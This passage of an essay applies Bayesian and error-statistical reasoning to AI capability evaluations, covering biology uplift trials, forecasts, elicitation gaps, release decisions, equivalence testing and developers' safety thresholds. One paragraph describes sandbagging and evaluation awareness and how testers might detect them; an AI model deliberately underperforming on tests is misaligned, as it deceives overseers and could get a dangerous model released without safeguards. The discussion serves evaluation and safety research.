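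A Bayesian could narrow the estimate by using earlier models' results as a prior. AISI calculated that METR's 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 with Mythos Preview excluded, and every 4.0 months with it included. So Mythos Preview hardly changed METR's software trend, though it was far above AISI's cyber trend. The two sets of tasks differ, and METR's may have been too short to reveal a larger jump. Much of the precision gained from the prior would come from assuming that Mythos Preview had followed the trend.

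METR's interval is wide even compared with recent progress. It runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, or about 2.7 doublings, which would take nearly 11 months at the rate AISI calculated. The estimate also depends on how METR fits the curve. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. The penalty works much like a Bayesian prior and affects the estimate most where there are few tasks.

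### No significant difference, and a 1.4-fold increase

A trial of laboratory skills had a surprising result in the other direction. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience worked with harmless substitutes for eight weeks on tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to large language models (LLMs) as well as the internet, and 76 the internet alone.

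The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with LLMs did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a one-sided p-value of 0.76. But Hong and colleagues also reported a Bayesian estimate that LLMs multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4.

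The 0.79 concerns finishing all three core tasks, whereas the Bayesian estimate predicts the effect of LLMs on a new task of the same kind. For that estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in the trial, including a preliminary pipetting test and a final measurement task. Participants with LLMs had higher success rates on four of the five. On growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with LLMs and 55% without.

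The main outcome was also too rare to rule out a modest benefit. Only nine people completed the core tasks. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, at least eight of the nine would have had to come from the LLM group. If LLMs really multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, four or fewer of the nine would still come from that group about 29% of the time. The severity of three claims shows what the main outcome did establish:

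| Claim about the core tasks | Severity |
|---|---|
| LLMs multiply success by less than 1.42 | 0.71 |
| LLMs multiply success by less than 2 | 0.86 |
| LLMs multiply success by less than 3 | 0.95 |

The Bayesian estimate is uncertain too. Its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even some harm. Hong and colleagues put the probability of any benefit on a typical task at 85.5%, which is odds of about six to one. Both analyses therefore leave room for a small benefit and count against a threefold one. (Both intervals happen to end at 2.62.)

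An error statistician would trust the main outcome more than the estimate of 1.4. The researchers had registered that outcome in advance, and the people assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers devised the combined analysis afterwards, because so few participants had succeeded. They also reported a p-value of 0.025 for growing cells among participants who attended nearly every session. With five independent tasks and no real effects, at least one p-value that low would occur 12% of the time. Participants with LLMs were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked within tasks, but these are far from 22 independent comparisons, because the same people pass through successive stages.

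A Bayesian could answer that ignoring most of the data is wasteful when the main outcome depends on nine people. That is a good reason to combine the tasks, but the result still depends on how similar the researchers assumed the tasks to be. Their estimate for a typical new task is based on only five tasks.

The choice of prior matters even more if the prior uses outside evidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on computers, and access to LLMs multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Suppose a Bayesian had used this result as the prior for the laboratory trial, given that a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of rates when success rates are low. Combining that prior with the trial's disappointing main outcome on a logarithmic scale, with each weighted by its precision, still gives an estimated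 ratio of about 3.3. A cautious prior centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on that scale, gives about 0.9.

Box's predictive check would have shown a problem with the first calculation. The laboratory result is about 2.5 standard errors below the prediction based on the computer study, so the two probably measure different things. Knowing the answer to a question may not help someone much with keeping cells alive. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

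### Experts' forecasts of the trial

Unlike the other results, the trial had numerical forecasts from a large group of people. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report predictions by 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They made them before learning the results. The last column treats each median forecast for the LLM group as an exact success rate:

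| Median forecast | Internet only | With LLMs | Chance of 4 or fewer successes in 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 0.004 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | about 1 in a million |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | under 1 in a billion |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | |

The overall forecast for the internet group was not bad. At a true rate of 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen 9% of the time. The forecast for the LLM group failed, though its p-value exaggerates the failure because it leaves out the forecasters' uncertainty. The trial's sample size was based on assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which were also too optimistic.

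The forecasters changed their views of the danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change this small is consistent with Bayesian reasoning. The trial tested one part of one route to an outbreak, with models from mid-2025, so even a very surprising result need not change an estimate of the overall risk much.

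The trial also cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026). Four new leading models came out while it was running, so a repeat would probably test different ones.

### When a score is lower than expected

Hong and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have got the most out of the LLMs. All participants had four hours of training, but 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, which could have helped them find out what was going wrong. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The METR post similarly warns that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice, or with tools that others later build around a model.

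Weak elicitation has clearly lowered scores in tests without human participants. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic's testers got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Other researchers raised the score on a set of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100%. The model was not dangerous, but Meta's low score was no evidence of that, because the claim had not passed a severe test. Adding more tasks with the same set-up would not have made the test severe.

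The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether the model could attack the industrial part, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first version's true completion rate had also been 30%, it would have failed ten times in a row about 3% of the time, and five times in a row about 17% of the time. AISI did not state how many attempts the first version made, so the improvement could be partly luck.

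Sometimes the test itself is faulty. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a score of 0% over many trials as a warning that a task or its scoring is broken. The 50-task example shows why. Suppose the developer gives a 1% chance to a broken test that no model could pass, and a 10% chance to a success rate anywhere between 0 and 0.30. The remaining 89% goes to the forecast of exactly 0.30. If the model solves no tasks, the forecast is all but ruled out, because it gives that score a probability of about 2 in 100 million. A broken test makes the score certain, while the spread of lower rates gives it a probability of 0.065. The chance that the test is broken is then

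0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10 × 0.065) = 0.6

A score of 7 would also be surprisingly low, but it would rule out a test that no model could pass.

Testers can often find the cause of an unexpected score by reading the logs of what the model did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists ways scores can understate capability. A model may refuse a task or stop without explanation, and automatic scoring counts both as failures. On web tasks, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs may stop a model that could have done the rest. Someone who removed the refusals or got past the pop-ups could get much more from the same model.

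Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to detect because the logs may look like honest failure. If a low score is equally probable from a weak model and a sandbagging one, the Bayes factor between those explanations is 1. Testers need a comparison that should give different results in the two cases, such as similar tasks that look less like a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that if testers miss the problem, a company may release a dangerous model without the safeguards, monitoring and access limits it needs.

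## What to do after one unexpected score: costs and the burden of proof

Testers who can't explain a score still have to decide what to do with the model. That decision depends on what the score shows and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### When weak evidence is enough

Suppose that delaying the release costs 1 unit and that, if the model is dangerous, the delay prevents a harm costing 50. If p is the probability of danger, releasing now has an expected cost of 50p. Delay is therefore worthwhile when

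50 × p > 1, or p > 0.02

For the sake of illustration, treat a wrong forecast as danger. With the Bayes factor of 2.9 from the even spread, the probabilities and costs are:

| Probability of danger before the test | After a score of 23 | Expected cost of releasing | Cheaper choice before the test | Cheaper choice after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.15 | release | release |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.4 | release | delay |
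| 3% | 8.3% | 4.2 | delay | delay |

In the middle row, the model is still 97% likely to be safe, but the weak evidence changes the decision because a Bayes factor of about 2 is enough to raise the probability that the model is unsafe from 1% to the 2% threshold for delay. In the top row, even a Bayes factor of 17, the largest that any alternative can give, would leave that probability below 2%. In the bottom row, the developer should delay even before seeing the score, though a score of 15 would have reduced the probability to 0.5% and justified release.

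A forecast can be wrong without there being any danger. If danger means a success rate above the policy's limit of 0.40, the figure falls from 2.9% to about 2.3%, which is barely enough to justify the delay.

The costs are harder to estimate than the probabilities. If the delay would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 4%, and the developer in the middle row should release. Delay can also hurt a developer's competitive position. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted it, so the company was acting on its general view of the risk, like the developer in the bottom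 row.

If the possible harm is large enough, the test can't affect the decision. For a harm that would cost 5,000, the threshold is 0.02%. If the probability starts at 1%, no score on the 50 tasks could bring it that low, since even a score of 15 leaves it at 0.16%. The developer then needs either much stronger evidence or safeguards that reduce the harm.

### Making danger the hypothesis to reject

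A developer who doesn't want to choose a prior can use a Neyman–Pearson test, but has to decide which mistake to make rare. Using the forecast of 0.30 as the test hypothesis limits false alarms. If releasing a dangerous model would be worse than a false alarm, the test hypothesis should be that the model is dangerous, and the developer should have to reject that hypothesis before release.

Suppose that a success rate of 0.50 is the level of concern. A model with that rate would solve 23 tasks or fewer 34% of the time, so the score of 23, although high enough to reject the forecast of 0.30, does not rule out 0.50. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the success rate is about 0.58. To rule out 0.50 at the 5% level, the model would have had to solve 18 tasks or fewer.

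A score of at least 27 would show that the model is above the policy's limit of 0.40, and a score of 13 or less would show that it is below. A score from 14 to 26 would show neither, so the decision would depend on the burden of proof. The developer adds no safeguards if someone must first prove that the model needs them, but adds them if someone must first prove that it doesn't.

Statisticians call the general method equivalence testing. As *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* describes, it reverses the usual test by testing the hypothesis that the true effect is larger than the smallest one that matters. Medical researchers use it to check that a cheaper drug is no worse than an expensive one. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, psychologists took it up when they repeated experiments whose findings they doubted, such as Daryl Bem's 2011 studies of whether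 people can foresee the future. A non-significant result in a repeat would not have shown that the effect was absent.

The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the range of unimportant differences. Suppose the developer wants to show that the success rate is within 0.10 of the forecast. The developer must then reject both 0.40 and 0.20. Even a score of exactly 15 fails:

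P(15 or fewer, if the rate is 0.40) = 0.096

P(15 or more, if the rate is 0.20) = 0.061

Both figures are above 0.05. No score can pass both tests, because rejecting 0.40 requires 13 or fewer successes and rejecting 0.20 requires 16 or more. A score of 60 in 200 would pass both easily. If the only concern is that the model may be too capable, the developer needs only the test against 0.40.

The result depends on the smallest difference that matters, which cannot be derived from the data. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to choose that difference. For a safety evaluation, the choice should be based on an analysis of how much harm a model could do at different success rates.

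### How developers have acted on "cannot rule out"

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy put the burden of proof on releasing a model without stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy required these safeguards for any model that had reached a danger threshold, or that Anthropic had not yet found to be far enough below it. A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include filters on dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

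In Claude Opus 4's system card, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if Claude multiplied the score by 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if it multiplied it by 5 or more. The average score was 25% ± 13% in the control group and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. This was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

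A rough calculation supports that decision. If the ± 13% is the spread among nine people in each group, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a 95% margin, the interval is 1.4 to 4.4. If it is a standard error, the interval is 0.8 to 7.6. All three intervals include 2.8. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70, which Anthropic judged low enough. Its interval stays below 2.8 only if the ± 13% is the spread among people, so Anthropic also needed other tests to justify clearing it.

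Those other tests gave mixed results for Opus 4. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would rule out the danger, one above 80% would point to ASL-3, and anything in between would require more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion, which is a fair question because no formula combined these results.

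The decision also had relatively small downsides, so a lower probability of danger was enough to justify it. Anthropic could still release the model, and it expected the filters to need only moderate extra computing and to block some legitimate questions. It could remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. Anthropic reports in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had started preparing them when its previous model did not yet need them.

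OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, before releasing the model. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. After a few days of preliminary testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored the model during training and testing.

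OpenAI then looked for other evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but the test's answers might have leaked into its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Until then, OpenAI had taken precautions for less than a month because it could not rule out that level, while testers looked for a firmer answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days after the conclusion, with stronger protections.

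Anthropic was slower to apply the same standard to a threshold for AI research. In November 2026, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 estimated that its models were improving at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic still judged that its use of the model had not reached the threshold, which was a doubling of the pace of its research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that the estimate can't rule out a factor of 2, since 32 of the company's 100 refits of the data had reached it. He is right about the statistics, but a faster rate of improvement can have causes other than AI, so AI's own contribution could be below 2 even if the total was above it.

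The outside evidence was no more decisive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives METR's estimate of the same rate as 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other people can't fully check the conclusion.

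Mowshowitz reports that the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy covers both observed and expected acceleration, and Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that models from July had crossed the threshold, but agreed that their risk of catastrophe was low. Crossing such a threshold is a reason for more precautions, but doesn't by itself show that a disaster is likely.

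### Short tests and moving thresholds

Critics can object that a developer who must rule out danger will never clear a model with a short test. With five tasks, even a score of zero can't rule out a success rate of 0.40, because a model with that rate would fail all five 8% of the time. With 50 tasks, a model whose success rate is exactly 0.30 would pass 13 or fewer, and so be cleared, only 33% of the time. Rare behaviour requires even more attempts, since ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 without a single case.

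The obvious reply is that a short test provides little evidence of safety. With 200 tasks and a cut-off of 68, the same model would have about a 90% chance of being cleared. Requiring proof of danger before imposing safeguards also creates a bad incentive, because a developer who wants to avoid them would do best to run as few tasks as possible. With five tasks, only a perfect score would trigger them. The developer has a reason to pay for a longer test if release without safeguards requires proof of safety.

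This reply is weaker when the developer can't get more tasks and the safeguards are costly. The expected-cost rule can then clear a model based on earlier evidence, which the reversed test can't do. In the top row of the first table, the model remains safe enough to release after a score of 23. But a regulator may reasonably refuse to accept the developer's own starting probability of 0.1%.

Another objection is that a developer can move the threshold after seeing the result. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic's May 2025 policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although the company treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's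 *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

Some changes to a threshold are sensible, because people who set one before they understand a danger may put it in the wrong place. But a developer can still judge a model it has already tested by the old threshold, publish the result under both, and apply only the new one to later models.

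Misuse of a vague threshold is harder to detect than a change to a clear one. Mowshowitz asks which higher number in the Mythos 5.2 biology tests would have triggered the next level. Even the Opus 4 trial had this problem, because its ratio of 2.53 was within the stated limit and Anthropic used its discretion to act more cautiously. Another company could use the same discretion to excuse a ratio of 2.9. If Anthropic had required the top of the interval to be below 2.8, the result would have triggered the safeguards without any discretion.

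### What to fix before the only run

Developers' published policies already settle some questions in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, commitments to bring out a model's full abilities, and timetables for testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. A developer who will get only one run should also write down, with a date:

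- **The expected range and its probability.** The developer should also state whether the range allows for uncertainty about the 0.30, since a score of 23 is a surprise only if it doesn't.
- **The basis of the range.** This includes the earlier models, their tasks and test set-up, and any allowance for related tasks.
- **The treatment of spoiled runs.** The developer should also name someone to judge any cases that the rules don't cover, without knowing the total score.
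- **The action that each result triggers.** The developer should state who can override it, and promise to publish any override with the reasons.

Overrides matter because some frameworks allow them. OpenAI's, for example, lets the company's leaders reject its safety advisers' recommendations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it advances to each new stage. Such a review constrains the company more if the reviewers have agreed beforehand which results would stop the model from advancing.

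For the 50-task example and a limit of 0.40, the plan of action might be:

| Tasks solved | Chance at a rate of 0.30 | Chance at a rate of 0.50 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 2% | under 0.1% | Add safeguards until checks rule out broken tasks, refusals and sandbagging |
| 9 to 13 | 31% | under 0.1% | Release without extra safeguards |
| 14 to 22 | 66% | 24% | Release with extra safeguards |
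| 23 to 26 | 1% | 42% | Release with extra safeguards and look for leaks and scoring errors |
| 27 or more | under 0.1% | 34% | Delay release while outside testers investigate |

In this plan, the developer checks the test whenever a score falls outside the expected range, even if the score is reassuringly low. The safeguards depend instead on the limit. If the developer finds that leaked answers explain a score of 23, the safeguards stay in place, because the test has provided no valid evidence that the model is below the limit.

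Before running the test, the developer can also see from the table that a model exactly as capable as forecast would need extra safeguards about two times in three. If that is too expensive, the developer can pay for more tasks or accept a greater risk of clearing a dangerous model, and should choose before anyone knows the score.
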